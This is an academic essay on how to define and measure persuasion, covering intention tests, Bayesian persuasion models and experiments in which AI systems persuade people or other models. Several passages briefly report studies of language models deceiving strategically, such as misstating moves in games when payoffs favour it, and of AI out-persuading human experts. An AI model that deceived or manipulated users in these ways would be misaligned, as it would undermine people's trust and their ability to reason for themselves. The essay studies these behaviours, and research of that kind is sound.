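Ward and colleagues build on an earlier version of this test from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. The earlier test first finds the variables that an agent intends to affect, such as the buyer's credence. It then finds the value that she intends to bring about, which is the best for her among those she thinks possible. Ward and colleagues object to this second stage with the example of a video app that scores highest when a user falls asleep with it running. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the app intends people to watch only by falling asleep, which it cannot influence, and does not intend the ordinary viewing that it chose its videos to produce. On Ward and colleagues' definition, the app intends the ordinary viewing and does not intend people to watch by falling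 asleep.

The definitions also differ on unlikely outcomes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think it strange to say that someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win, and suggest "hopes" instead. By that standard, the seller in case 3 only hopes to convince the buyer. Ashton argues that if an assassin fires from so far away that he will probably miss, but hits, he intended to hit, since otherwise people could attempt long shots with impunity. Ashton's view fits persuasion better, since advocates can persuade people even when they are unlikely to succeed.

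What a person intended can depend on which alternative the modeller compares the action with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both effects if the alternative is not working, but only to impress her if the alternative is a job with the same pay that would please his parents instead. Likewise, if the seller's alternative was to lend the buyer the car for a week, which would have convinced him equally well, his belief no longer counts under the test as her reason for showing the report. Silence is the natural comparison for persuasion, because the question is why she communicated at all.

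Ashton's definition of direct intent requires that the agent had a choice, could observe the result, foresaw that the action could cause it, and aimed at it. But the aim can be implicit, which Ashton says is the case whenever another available action was less likely to cause the result. The seller in case 1 could have broken the law, and the buyer would then have been less likely to trust the gearbox. Taken literally, the clause therefore counts her as a persuader. Ashton defends it as a reflection of what courts do when they cannot observe a defendant's intent directly. That makes it a reasonable rule of evidence, but using it as a definition removes the difference between cases 1 and 2.

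### Mixed motives and self-deception

Most sellers who comply with a disclosure law also want to sell the car. Suppose there is no second buyer, so the seller faces the fine and stands to gain 400. Showing the report is worth 390 to her. If she withholds it and the buyer is convinced anyway, she gets 400 minus the fine of 1,000, or −600. She would still show it, so by the simple test she did not intend to convince him, even though she would have shown him the report without any law.

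Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner noticed this problem in a case where Louis plants a bomb at a lunch table to kill two people. He would plant it even if either one were going to die anyway, so the simple test implies that he intended neither death. Their solution, which Ward and colleagues adopt, is to look for a smallest set of outcomes that, if all were guaranteed, would make the alternative at least as good. For the seller, guaranteeing only the buyer's belief gives −600, and guaranteeing only the absence of a fine gives 0. Guaranteeing both gives 400, which beats 390, so she intended both. If the sale had been worth only 5 to her, less than the trouble of finding the report, guaranteeing no fine would have been enough by itself, and the test would exclude the belief. This distinction is sensible, but a regulator would need to know her payoffs to apply it.

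People can also be wrong about their own aims. A doctor who earns commission on a drug may sincerely believe she recommends it for her patients' sake. Carroll and colleagues report Baron's view that someone can manipulate without being aware of intending to, as long as they have an aim and are reckless about how they achieve it. Something similar is plausible for persuasion, and the counterfactual test doesn't rely on self-knowledge. If the doctor's recommendations change when she earns the same commission whatever she prescribes, the money was one of her reasons. This would show that she had misdescribed why she wanted to convince patients, not that she hadn't intended to convince them.

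### Firms and programs

Suppose a dealership tells its salesmen to hand every buyer the favourable report. A new salesman believes the law requires it, but the manager wrote the rule because it sells cars. Only the salesman is in the position of the seller in case 1. Ashton notes that criminal law treats someone who uses an unwitting person to commit a crime as if he had used a tool. By analogy, the manager persuaded the buyer through the salesman.

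Intent is harder to attribute to a firm when nobody in it has the intention. For example, one branch might start handing out reports by accident and see its sales rise, and head office might then copy the branch's whole routine without asking which part worked. Ashton suggests that intent may not need a single human mind, because corporate offences exist, but acknowledges the reply that companies consist of people who have intentions. The counterfactual test can still be applied to the firm as one agent. If head office would drop the routine once sales no longer depended on it, the firm uses the routine in order to sell. It is less clear whether the firm intends to change beliefs, because nobody there may have considered how the reports work.

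Software that developers have optimised for an outcome raises the same difficulty. Ward and colleagues propose a behavioural version of their test, in which an observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system then acts differently. They prove that this version agrees with the original for an agent that would choose optimally under any such change and departs from its default only when doing so is strictly better. They tried it on GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. When a user with a suspected heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get him to seek help.

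Another trial shows how the test can give a wrong result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, the result implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may have revealed what the text was about, or made GPT-4 weigh harmlessness more heavily. In either case, the sentence did more than establish that the user already knew how to make the explosive. Experiments on people would have the same problem, since a seller who hears that the buyer is already convinced may also wonder who convinced him.

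A system can also fail the behavioural test even though its training rewarded the outcome. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained a program on levels where the coin always lay at the far right. When they later put the coin in front of it, the program ignored the coin and ran to the end. By the behavioural test, it did not intend to get the coin. Similarly, a sales program could learn to recite favourable reports to everybody, including buyers who are already convinced. Carroll and colleagues therefore distinguish incentive from intent. An incentive exists when a behaviour raises the system's reward in training. They ascribe intent when the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. There is no consensus on how to establish intent.

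### Sensitivity to incentives in place of intention

Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, avoid the question of whether language models have intentions by asking what a system's behaviour depends on. They call deception strategic when a system can produce true output but selectively produces misleading output where rewards or instructions favour it. They suggest drawing the same distinction for persuasion. A sales program would persuade strategically if it made buyers more confident that the product was sound when it worked for the seller, but not when it was instructed to advise the buyer.

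Experimenters can measure behavioural signs of intent without settling what goes on inside the system. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) used two-player games in which a model could misstate the move it was going to make. Several models misstated their moves more often when the payoffs favoured it, which is hard to explain as random error. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) also uses a behavioural proxy, measuring whether models recommend deception, and notes that whether they can deceive at all is still debated because internal intent is hard to establish.

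The substitute still distinguishes systematic influence from accident, which matters to anyone predicting what a system will do for a new operator. But sensitivity is a tendency across many conversations, so it can't show whether a particular message was an attempt to persuade. It also doesn't separate aims from side effects. The seller in case 1 hands over reports to avoid a fine and would stop if the law changed, so her effect on buyers' beliefs depends on an incentive even though she isn't trying to convince anyone.

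The substitute also fails to count a campaigner as a persuader if she would hand out the same leaflets whatever anyone paid her or told her to do. Yet she clearly is one, and she would stop only if everyone already agreed with her.

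## Belief change alone, whatever the persuader had in mind

An effect-only definition avoids the difficulty of finding out what the persuader knew or wanted, because it doesn't ask. A persuades B about a claim p when

1. A communicates a message m, and
2. B's credence in p changes because of m.

The first clause leaves out "to B" because the buyer in case 4 overhears a report the seller is reading to somebody else. All seven cases count as persuasion under this definition, because the buyer's credence rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in each. The sealed report that turns out to be unfavourable and puts him off also counts.

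### Persuading as an effect of speaking

The philosopher J. L. Austin classed persuading by its result. In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), he separated what people do in saying something, such as promising or warning, from what they bring about by saying it, such as persuading, alarming or amusing an audience. He called the second kind perlocutionary acts, and he allowed for effects that the speaker did not intend. *When words do things* (2014), a chapter on these acts, opens with one spouse asking where the milk is. The other says it is in the refrigerator, but the answer turns out to be less helpful than the speaker supposed.

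Ordinary usage gives some support to the idea that people can persuade each other by accident, as they can alarm or annoy each other by accident. "She accidentally persuaded him" is odd but makes sense, whereas "He accidentally murdered her" sounds like a contradiction because murder requires a guilty mind. O'Keefe took the need to add "accidentally" as a sign that persuasion is intentional, but it may show only that listeners assume an intention unless told otherwise.

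The wavering water worker is a harder test, because the minister's figures lead the worker to join a strike when the minister wanted the opposite. Burnell and Reeve model their account of persuasion on that of power by the political scientist Robert Dahl, in which A has power to the extent that he gets B to do something B would not otherwise have done. Bertrand Russell defined power more narrowly, as the production of intended effects. The minister persuaded the worker to strike if persuasion works like Dahl's power, but not if it works like Russell's. Burnell and Reeve conclude that the figures persuaded the worker but the minister did not, which combines parts of both accounts.

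The worker's beliefs may also have moved in two directions at once. Suppose he accepts the minister's point that 64 per cent is short of the 66 per cent the rules require, but also concludes that a strike with 64 per cent support will probably succeed. The minister has then persuaded him of the claim about the rules, as intended, but has still lost his support. Whether a message persuaded someone depends on which claim p we ask about.

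The example only partly supports an effect-only definition. Burnell and Reeve don't require intention for persuasion, but they do require reasons. They hold that an advertisement can influence a person without his knowing it, but cannot persuade him that way. The effect-only definition counts this unnoticed influence as persuasion too. It fits best when the subject of the sentence is a message ("the figures persuaded him"), because nobody expects a message to have an intention.

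### Systems whose intentions are unclear

Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, define AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs. They accept that persuasion usually requires intent, but leave it out because it is hard to know whether to attribute a change in belief to the system's intent. In 2022, Google had an engineer, Blake Lemoine, check whether its conversational model LaMDA used discriminatory language, and over many exchanges he became convinced that LaMDA was sentient. Burtell and Woodside call this inadvertent persuasion because Google did not want LaMDA to convince anyone of that. Human authors have unplanned effects too. Burtell and Woodside point out that Upton Sinclair wrote *The Jungle* to win support for socialism, but his readers demanded safer food.

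People who assess AI risks have a similar reason to start from effects. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the risk of persuasion and manipulation as models causing significant shifts in human or model opinions through dialogue, especially by unfair means. The description does not mention the model's intent.

Uncertainty about what a persuader intended is a good reason to leave intention out of a measurement of persuasion, but a weaker reason to leave it out of the definition. A coroner can record that arsenic killed a man without knowing whether anyone gave it to him on purpose, but that finding alone doesn't show that he was murdered.

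### Honest mistakes

The effect-only definition counts every mistake that somebody believes as persuasion. If a railway clerk misreads the timetable and tells a passenger that the last train leaves at 11.40, when it leaves at 11.10, and he believes her, she has persuaded him under this definition, just as the seller in case 4 persuaded a buyer she didn't know was there. The definition also covers a speaker who defends a tax so badly that her listener turns against it. Most people would say that the clerk misinformed the passenger and that the speaker failed to persuade her listener.

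Defenders can reply that the harm is the same whatever the motive. If the buyer pays 8,400 and the gearbox is faulty, he has paid 4,400 more than the car is worth to him, whether the seller showed him the report to win the sale or he overheard it. A regulator estimating how much buyers lose through misleading reports has to count both cases. An experimenter can also measure belief change without knowing the motive, by giving a message to a random half of a group and comparing the two halves' beliefs afterwards.

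As with foreseen belief change, these reasons justify tracking the effect but not calling it persuasion. Motive also affects how much harm will follow. The clerk will give the right time once someone points out her mistake, while a forger will look for another buyer. A regulator who knew only how much each had changed one person's credence wouldn't know which of them to worry about.

In most experiments the dispute over motive doesn't arise, because the researchers give the persuader a position to argue for. Their measurements are useful under any of these definitions, since the ones that require knowledge or intention also require that a belief actually changed. But researchers measure belief change in several ways, which can give different results for the same conversation.

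### One conversation on five measures

Suppose another buyer starts with a credence of 0.30 that the gearbox is sound. The seller sends him four messages, and after each one the buyer reports his credence: 0.55, 0.70, 0.58 and 0.45. A month later he reports 0.32. Assume he reports honestly and would have stayed at 0.30 if they had never spoken. He values the car as the first buyer did, so the most he will pay is 4,000 plus 6,000 times his credence. The seller still wants at least 8,000.

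| Measure | Before | Later | Does it show persuasion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence at the end | 0.30 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Answer to "Is the gearbox sound?" | Probably not | Probably not | No |
| Highest credence during the conversation | 0.30 | 0.70 | Yes, for a while |
| Buys at 8,000 after the conversation | No | No | No |
| Credence a month later | 0.30 | 0.32 | Hardly |

If the seller had asked for a decision after her second message, the buyer would have paid up to 8,200 and she would have sold the car. By the end of the conversation, his limit had fallen to 6,700. Whether he buys also depends on the seller's price. Before the conversation his limit was 5,800, so a seller willing to accept 6,500 could not have sold him the car then but could have at the end, even though he still thought the gearbox was probably faulty.

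Given his valuation of the car, the credences determine every other entry in the table, but not vice versa. That is a reason to prefer credence as the measure wherever people can report it accurately.

### Ratings before and after

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used several of these measures. Their targets were 6,923 people, in 18,978 conversations across four experiments. In the first three experiments, each person rated a British policy proposal on three scales from 0 to 100, which the researchers averaged. The person then had a text conversation with a language model or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic.

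Compared with the control group, ordinary online workers raised agreement by 4.7 points. Elite competitive debaters, who had about eight hours of paid preparation and could earn bonuses, raised it by 8.3. The AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The control group shows how far ratings drift when nobody argues for the proposal, which helps establish that beliefs changed because of the persuader, as the definition requires. But a rating of agreement with a policy is closer to an attitude than to a credence, so a rating of 70 out of 100 doesn't mean that someone thinks a claim is 70 per cent likely to be true.

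The averages also can't show which people the persuader moved. An average shift of 13 points could mean that everybody moved by 13, or that a third moved by 39 and the rest didn't move. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore also counted conversions. Among people who began by opposing the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human persuader, depending on the group the persuader came from.

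Ratings measure belief change whether or not it brings people closer to the truth. In these conversations, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasive impact. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

### Switched answers

Researchers who test whether one language model can persuade another often count switched answers. In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) count a success when the target model abandons its answer for the one the persuading model advocates. They record switches to a third answer separately. An effect-only definition would also count those switches as persuasion, provided the message caused them.

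On factual exam questions, Zhao and colleagues used only those that the target had first answered correctly, so every successful persuader led it into an error. They also compared what happened when the persuader added different material to its message. It succeeded 46.3 per cent of the time when it left out its step-by-step reasoning and 65.8 per cent when it included it. Meaningless padding of the same length did nearly as well, at 62.3 per cent, and repeating the conclusion did better, at 70.9. Padding gives nobody a reason to change an answer, so these extra switches are persuasion on an effect-only definition but not on Burnell and Reeve's account. (Reasoning borrowed from a different model lowered the rate to 32.4 per cent, so content did matter.)

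Models can also change their answers a great deal without anyone trying to persuade them. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to choose a side on a controversial subject, presented an argument for the other side, and asked again. They asked a last time after eight unrelated questions. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano changed sides and stayed there in 69 per cent of trials when the argument appealed to authority, and in 52 per cent without any persuasive tactic, so the appeal to authority added only about 18 percentage points. Agents running on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B changed sides and stayed there in 87 per cent of trials without a tactic, more than with any of the five tactics tested. Jeong and colleagues add that an agent's stated position may only reflect compliance with the conversation.

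### Reports during the conversation

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had people rate their agreement with a claim before a conversation, after each message from the persuader, and at the end. The main data come from 255 people who each had one conversation with OpenAI's GPT-5. Some discussed a general claim (for example, that social media make people stupid), and others a decision of their own (for example, whether to leave a job). GPT-5 argued for the claim if the person had rated it at 50 or below, and against it otherwise.

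People moved further towards GPT-5's side than a control group did, whether they discussed general claims by text or by voice, or their own decisions. A control group is especially important here because GPT-5 always argued against the person's starting view. Someone who hastily rates a claim at 97 and then, on reflection, at 92 has moved in GPT-5's direction even if its messages had no effect. The control group contained just nine conversations, so it gives only a rough idea of how large such movements are.

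Moore and colleagues then sorted the reports of 84 people into two groups. In one, 44 people's beliefs barely changed, with an average final change of 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other 40 people's beliefs changed by 0.437 on average, shifting a lot early on and then drifting part of the way back. Measuring beliefs only before and after would have given an average change of about 0.23 for all 84, which describes neither group. The evidence about timing is tentative because the grouping mostly reflects how much people's beliefs changed overall. Asking for a number after every message may also have encouraged people to keep their answers steady.

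The project also used language models as stand-ins for human targets, and the results raise concerns about using them to avoid recruiting people. An ordinary model playing the target moved 0.076 further on average when the persuader kept repeating that the claim was true or false than when GPT-5 argued about it. In one case, repetition raised the model's credence from 0.03 to 0.92, while GPT-5's arguments left it at 0.03. A program that Moore and colleagues built to track related beliefs explicitly moved less under repetition than under argument.

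### What people and agents do afterwards

Behaviour can change without any change in belief, so it is not necessarily a stricter test of persuasion than a rating. After the exchanges about controversial subjects, Jeong and colleagues gave agents an unrelated task. Web research took 96 seconds on average after a persuasive conversation and 61 seconds after a neutral one with the same structure. But agents that had neither conversation took 83 seconds, so much of the gap comes from the neutral conversation making agents faster. The persuasive conversation also increased web activity whether or not the agent had changed sides, and the agents that were easiest to persuade did not reliably show the largest differences.

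A purchase or a donation is better evidence, because it bears on what the persuader was arguing for. In Hackenburg and colleagues' fourth experiment, 2,888 people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Some first talked to Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, some to one of 18 professional canvassers, and a control group to a model about an unrelated subject. Compared with the control group, Claude's group gave an average of 21.3 pence more and the canvassers' group 6.6 pence more. These figures measure success in raising money, so a person who gave after concluding that the charity does good work counts the same as one who gave because it felt awkward not to.

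An earlier paper by several of the same researchers, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), compared attitudes with behaviour in two experiments on 14,779 people. AI systems raised the rate of signing real petitions by 19.7 percentage points, but the researchers found no evidence that effects on attitudes were correlated with effects on behaviour. Providing information drove the changes in attitude, but they found no evidence that it drove the changes in behaviour. If this holds up, a campaign might choose a different script depending on whether it measured opinions or signatures.

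### How long the change has to last

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to their participants. In the policy experiments, 2,782 people rated the proposals again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the effect of the AI systems had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, people received a new £1 about four and a half months later, and neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

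The small remaining effect eases the concern that people may give whatever ratings they think the researchers want. As Hackenburg and colleagues argue, it is hard to see why a wish to please the researchers would still favour the proposals months later. But most of the original effect had gone by then, and we cannot tell from the follow-up how much of that original effect was sincere.

A person can be persuaded even if the change in belief later fades. If a prosecutor convinces a juror on Monday and he votes to convict on Tuesday, she persuaded him, even if he has doubts by Christmas. How long a change needs to last depends on when the person will act on it. For the donors, it had to last only a few minutes, but a campaigner who wins over a voter in the spring needs it to last until the election.

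## Belief change in listeners who update rationally

A new belief may fade because there was never much reason for it. Economists have concentrated instead on listeners who change their minds exactly as far as Bayes' rule requires, and have asked how much a persuader can influence them. Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) distinguishes two ways of getting someone to do something. One is to offer incentives, which in their usage include both payment and coercion. The other is persuasion, "by which we mean anything which changes beliefs".

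Like Burnell and Reeve, they exclude threats and offers. Otherwise their definition depends only on the effect, and is so broad that it doesn't mention communication. Their model is much narrower. In it, a sender decides what information a receiver will get, hoping to influence what the receiver does with it.

### The prosecutor and the judge

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict and considers a wrongful conviction as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so she convicts if her credence in guilt is at least 0.5. (At exactly 0.5 she has no preference, and they assume that she does what the prosecutor wants.) The prosecutor and the judge both start with a credence in guilt of 0.3. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, including whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to run, and he must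 by law report the full result. The judge knows what he chose and why.

With no investigation, she acquits everyone. If the investigation always uncovers the truth, she convicts the 30 per cent who are guilty. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, but also does so 3/7 of the time when he is innocent. Out of 100 defendants, the results are:

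| Investigation points to | Guilty | Innocent | Judge's credence in guilt | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt | 30 | 30 | 0.5 | Convicts |
| Innocence | 0 | 40 | 0 | Acquits |

She convicts 60 defendants, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

No investigation could get the prosecutor more convictions. The judge convicts only when at least half the defendants with a given result are guilty, and there are 30 guilty defendants, so she can convict at most 60. To reach 60, the prosecutor must get every guilty defendant convicted, using evidence that is only just strong enough. The judge is therefore certain that the defendants she acquits are innocent, but thinks each defendant she convicts is as likely to be innocent as guilty.

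The investigation doesn't make the judge's verdicts more accurate. If she acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence, she would be right 70 times out of 100. With the prosecutor's evidence, she correctly convicts 30 defendants and correctly acquits 40, so she is still right 70 times. The prosecutor tells her everything he finds, so whether he deceives her depends on how deception is defined.

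### Why the average credence stays the same

The judge's credence goes to 0.5 in 60 cases and to 0 in 40, an average of 0.3, which is where she started. The same is true of any evidence and any listener who follows Bayes' rule. Write H for the claim and s for a possible result. The average posterior is each posterior multiplied by the probability of the result that leads to it, added up over all the results:

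Σ P(s) × P(H | s) = Σ P(s | H) × P(H) = P(H)

The first step is Bayes' theorem with both sides multiplied by P(s). The second holds because some result must occur, so the probabilities P(s | H) add up to 1. Intuitively, if a listener expected the evidence to make him more confident on average, he ought to be more confident already.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also show the converse, that some investigation will produce any spread of posteriors whose average is the prior. The persuader can therefore forget about witnesses and forensic tests and simply choose the best spread:

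V(C₀) = max Σ P(s) × v(C_s), where Σ P(s) × C_s = C₀

Here C₀ is the listener's prior, C_s is the listener's posterior after result s, and v(C_s) is how much the persuader gains from what the listener does at that credence.

The answer can be read off a graph of v. For the prosecutor, v is 0 at every credence below 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 up. A string stretched tightly over the top of this graph would rise in a straight line from 0 at a credence of 0 to 1 at a credence of 0.5, and then stay level. Economists call this line the concave closure of v. Its height at the prior is the most that the persuader can get on average, so with a prior of 0.3 he can get at most 0.6. He gains from providing information only where the line is above the graph, so a prosecutor whose judge would already convict does best to provide none.

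The same method works for the used car. Suppose the price is fixed at 8,500, which the buyer will pay if his credence that the gearbox is sound is at least 0.75. The usual inspection produces a favourable report, and a sale, half the time. If the seller could choose the inspection, she would want one that passes every sound car and a third of the unsound ones. Two-thirds of cars would then pass, and a pass would raise the buyer's credence from 0.5 to 0.75, just enough for him to buy. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that a car salesman may benefit from saying frankly that a car is wrong for certain customers, because other customers will then trust him more.

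### Knowing the direction in advance

The seller who passes on a sealed report doesn't know whether the buyer's credence will rise to 0.8 or fall to 0.2. Because she shares his prior, she expects it to average 0.5.

No other choice of evidence would let her know in advance which way the buyer's credence will move. If every possible result raised his credence, the average would be higher than the prior, which the proof rules out. So a persuader who has the same prior and information as a rational listener can never know that new evidence will raise his credence. If the knowledge condition requires her to know the direction of the change, she can't persuade him with evidence that neither of them has seen.

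Suppose instead that she knows the gearbox is sound but hasn't read the report. She expects a favourable report with probability 0.8, so she expects his credence to average 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If she knew it was unsound, she would expect 0.32. *Posterior Probabilities* (2020) proves the general result: someone who knows that a claim is true always gives more probability to high posteriors, and less to low ones, than the listener does. Evidence therefore tends to help the side that is right. Even so, the seller has a 20 per cent chance of lowering the buyer's credence, and she can't know whether she will without reading the report.

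If the condition requires a probability of at least 0.9 instead of knowledge, a seller who knows the gearbox is sound can meet it by ordering more inspections. With five independent reports, the probability that most are favourable is about 0.94.

However, a seller with no private information can meet it too. Suppose a test detects one rare fault, so it passes every sound car and 80 per cent of unsound ones. If the seller shares the buyer's credence of 0.5, she thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the car will pass, which would raise his credence to 0.56, and a 10 per cent chance that it will fail, which would lower his credence to 0. She is likely to make him slightly more confident, but she doesn't expect to do so on average. We could exclude her by requiring the persuader to expect an average increase. But that would also exclude the prosecutor, who is plainly trying to persuade the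 judge but leaves the judge's average credence at 0.3.

### Starting from different priors

The proof uses the listener's own probabilities for the results. A persuader with a different prior will assign them different probabilities, and can expect the listener's credence to rise. If the seller is 90 per cent confident that the gearbox is sound, she puts the chance of a favourable report at 0.74 and expects the buyer's credence to average about 0.64, while the buyer still expects it to average 0.5.

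Two people who disagree therefore often both welcome new evidence, because each expects it to convince the other. *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) shows that a persuader can gain from disagreement even when she thinks the listener is already too optimistic. In the paper's example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a new project. The project's benefit may be 1, 1.5 or 2, and the bureaucrat's effort equals the benefit he expects.

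| Benefit | Politician's credence | Bureaucrat's credence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The bureaucrat expects a benefit of 1.7 and the politician expects only 1.1. She would be foolish to run a test that revealed the benefit exactly, because she thinks his effort would fall to 1.1 on average. But she can run a pilot that reveals only whether the benefit is 1.5. If it is, his effort drops to 1.5. If it isn't, he thinks 2 is five times as likely as 1 and raises his effort to 1.83. He gives this second result a probability of 0.6, so he expects his effort to average 1.7, the same as without the pilot. She gives it a probability of 0.9, so she expects his effort to average 1.8.

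Alonso and Câmara also prove that disagreement doesn't make any new spread of posteriors possible. Whatever evidence the politician uses, if one result would raise the bureaucrat's expectation, another would lower it. So the politician has a reason to expect success but doesn't know she will succeed. If her prior is badly wrong, she is also wrong to expect success.

### Listeners who misjudge evidence

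Real judges and buyers often depart from Bayes' rule. *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2020) extends the theory to many of these mistakes. It concentrates on cases where a fixed function converts the credence given by Bayes' rule into the one the listener adopts. In these cases, the persuader can adjust his payoffs for the listener's mistake and then use the string method as before.

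One common mistake is to update too little. Suppose the judge changes her belief only half as much as she should. To get her from 0.3 to 0.5, the prosecutor needs evidence that would take a rational judge to 0.7. His best investigation now points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants but only about 13 innocent ones. She convicts 43 defendants instead of 60, and gets 87 verdicts right instead of 70. Her caution helps her because it forces the prosecutor to produce better evidence. De Clippel and Zhang similarly find that a customer who is biased against a firm's product may do better on average than an unbiased one.

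Her average credence is still 0.3, because she halves the upward and downward moves alike. That isn't true of a listener who gives too little weight to the prior, a mistake psychologists call base-rate neglect. Suppose a judge takes the square root of her prior odds before applying the likelihood ratio of any new evidence. Her prior odds on guilt are 3 to 7, or about 0.43, which she replaces with about 0.65. A report that is equally likely whether or not the defendant is guilty should leave her credence at 0.3, but it raises it to about 0.40. A prosecutor who understood her mistake could know in advance that a worthless report would raise her credence. A knowledge condition that includes direction is therefore easier to meet when the listener reasons badly.

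A listener's mistakes in updating can help or hurt the persuader. De Clippel and Zhang point out that the worst listener for him never updates, and the best believes whatever she hears. Between these extremes, they prove that for a large class of updating rules, no rule is better for the persuader than another in every situation. A listener's mistakes can also depend on what she hopes is true. The listener in *Persuading a Wishful Thinker* (2020) overestimates the probability of whatever would give her the highest payoff.

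### Commitment, disclosure and cheap talk

The prosecutor gets his 60 per cent only because he chooses the investigation openly, before he knows how it will turn out, and can't distort or hide the result. Economists call this commitment. Kamenica and Gentzkow think it fits several real situations. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), for example, the US Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Drug companies similarly have to register the design of a trial before they enrol patients.

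A committed prosecutor is a problem for the intention condition. When he reports the result, he is in the same position as the seller in case 1, because the law would make him report an unfavourable result too. If the condition applies only to his reason for sending the message, he hasn't persuaded the judge, even though he designed the whole investigation to get convictions. Defenders of the condition should therefore apply it to choosing the evidence as well as to reporting it.

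*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) compares two older models in which the sender already knows the facts. In verifiable disclosure, the sender can withhold information but can't lie, while in cheap talk he can say anything without penalty. When the sender's interests are very different from the receiver's, the receiver learns everything the sender knows under disclosure and nothing under cheap talk.

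| | Can design the investigation | Can withhold | Can lie | Convictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Yes | No | No | 60% |
| Verifiable disclosure | No | Yes | No | 30% |
| Cheap talk | No | Yes | Yes | 0% |

The middle figure is for a prosecutor who knows whether the defendant is guilty and can prove it. The judge realises that he would produce proof of guilt if he had it, so she takes silence as a sign of innocence and convicts only the guilty. With cheap talk, he is free to lie and she knows it. He would say "guilty" every time, so she ignores him and acquits everyone.

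Kartik's own model covers the cases between these extremes, where lying is possible but has some downside for the sender. Senders exaggerate and receivers discount their claims accordingly, so a sender who told the truth would seem worse than he is. Kartik's example is stock analysts, who tend to recommend a company's shares too favorably when their own firm has an underwriting relationship with it.

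The buyer who takes every report at face value does not reason this way. If he knew that the seller had a report and could withhold it, he would treat her silence as bad news. If he knew that she could forge one at no cost or risk, as in case 6, he would learn nothing from a favourable report.

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, put all three models into one framework and tested it on people. Their theory predicts that more commitment will reduce the information a sender reveals if his messages are verifiable, and increase it if they aren't. Commitment lets the prosecutor blur verifiable evidence that he would otherwise have to reveal in full, but it also makes unverifiable statements informative when the judge would otherwise ignore them. Participants responded to commitment broadly as predicted, but some senders behaved as if they hadn't noticed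 it, which Fréchette and colleagues call "commitment blindness". These senders revealed too much when messages were verifiable and too little when they weren't.

### Argument, emotion and framing

The obvious objection to this approach is that it treats persuasion only as supplying information, which leaves out most of what people ordinarily call persuasion. A closing speech gives the judge no new evidence, so it would not change the beliefs of a perfectly rational judge, who would already have drawn every conclusion the evidence supports. Yet lawyers work hard on closing speeches, choosing which facts to put first, describing the victim's suffering, and explaining how one piece of evidence bears on another.

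Kamenica and Gentzkow could reply that the model is a benchmark that shows how far a persuader can go with a listener who makes no mistakes. They suggest that if real persuasion systematically harms its audience, limited rationality may be involved. That is a sensible use for the model, but a benchmark doesn't explain how the speech works. De Clippel and Zhang's method also covers listeners who believe what they want to believe, but it requires that a listener's response to a result not depend on its label. A juror who responds differently to "a 90 per cent survival rate" and "a 10 per cent death rate" breaks this requirement, so the method still leaves out framing.

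*Change my view* offers a more ambitious reply, in which some rhetoric works by changing the assumptions that listeners use to interpret evidence. Suppose two buyers each have a credence of 0.5 that the gearbox is sound. They agree that an honest inspector's reports have the usual rates, and that an inspector who takes bribes would pass 80 per cent of unsound cars and 40 per cent of sound ones. The first buyer is 90 per cent sure that this inspector is honest, and the second is only 10 per cent sure. After the same favourable report, Bayes' rule raises the first buyer's credence to about 0.75 and lowers the second's to about 0.37. More reports from this inspector will not persuade the second buyer, so the seller should talk about the inspector's honesty first.

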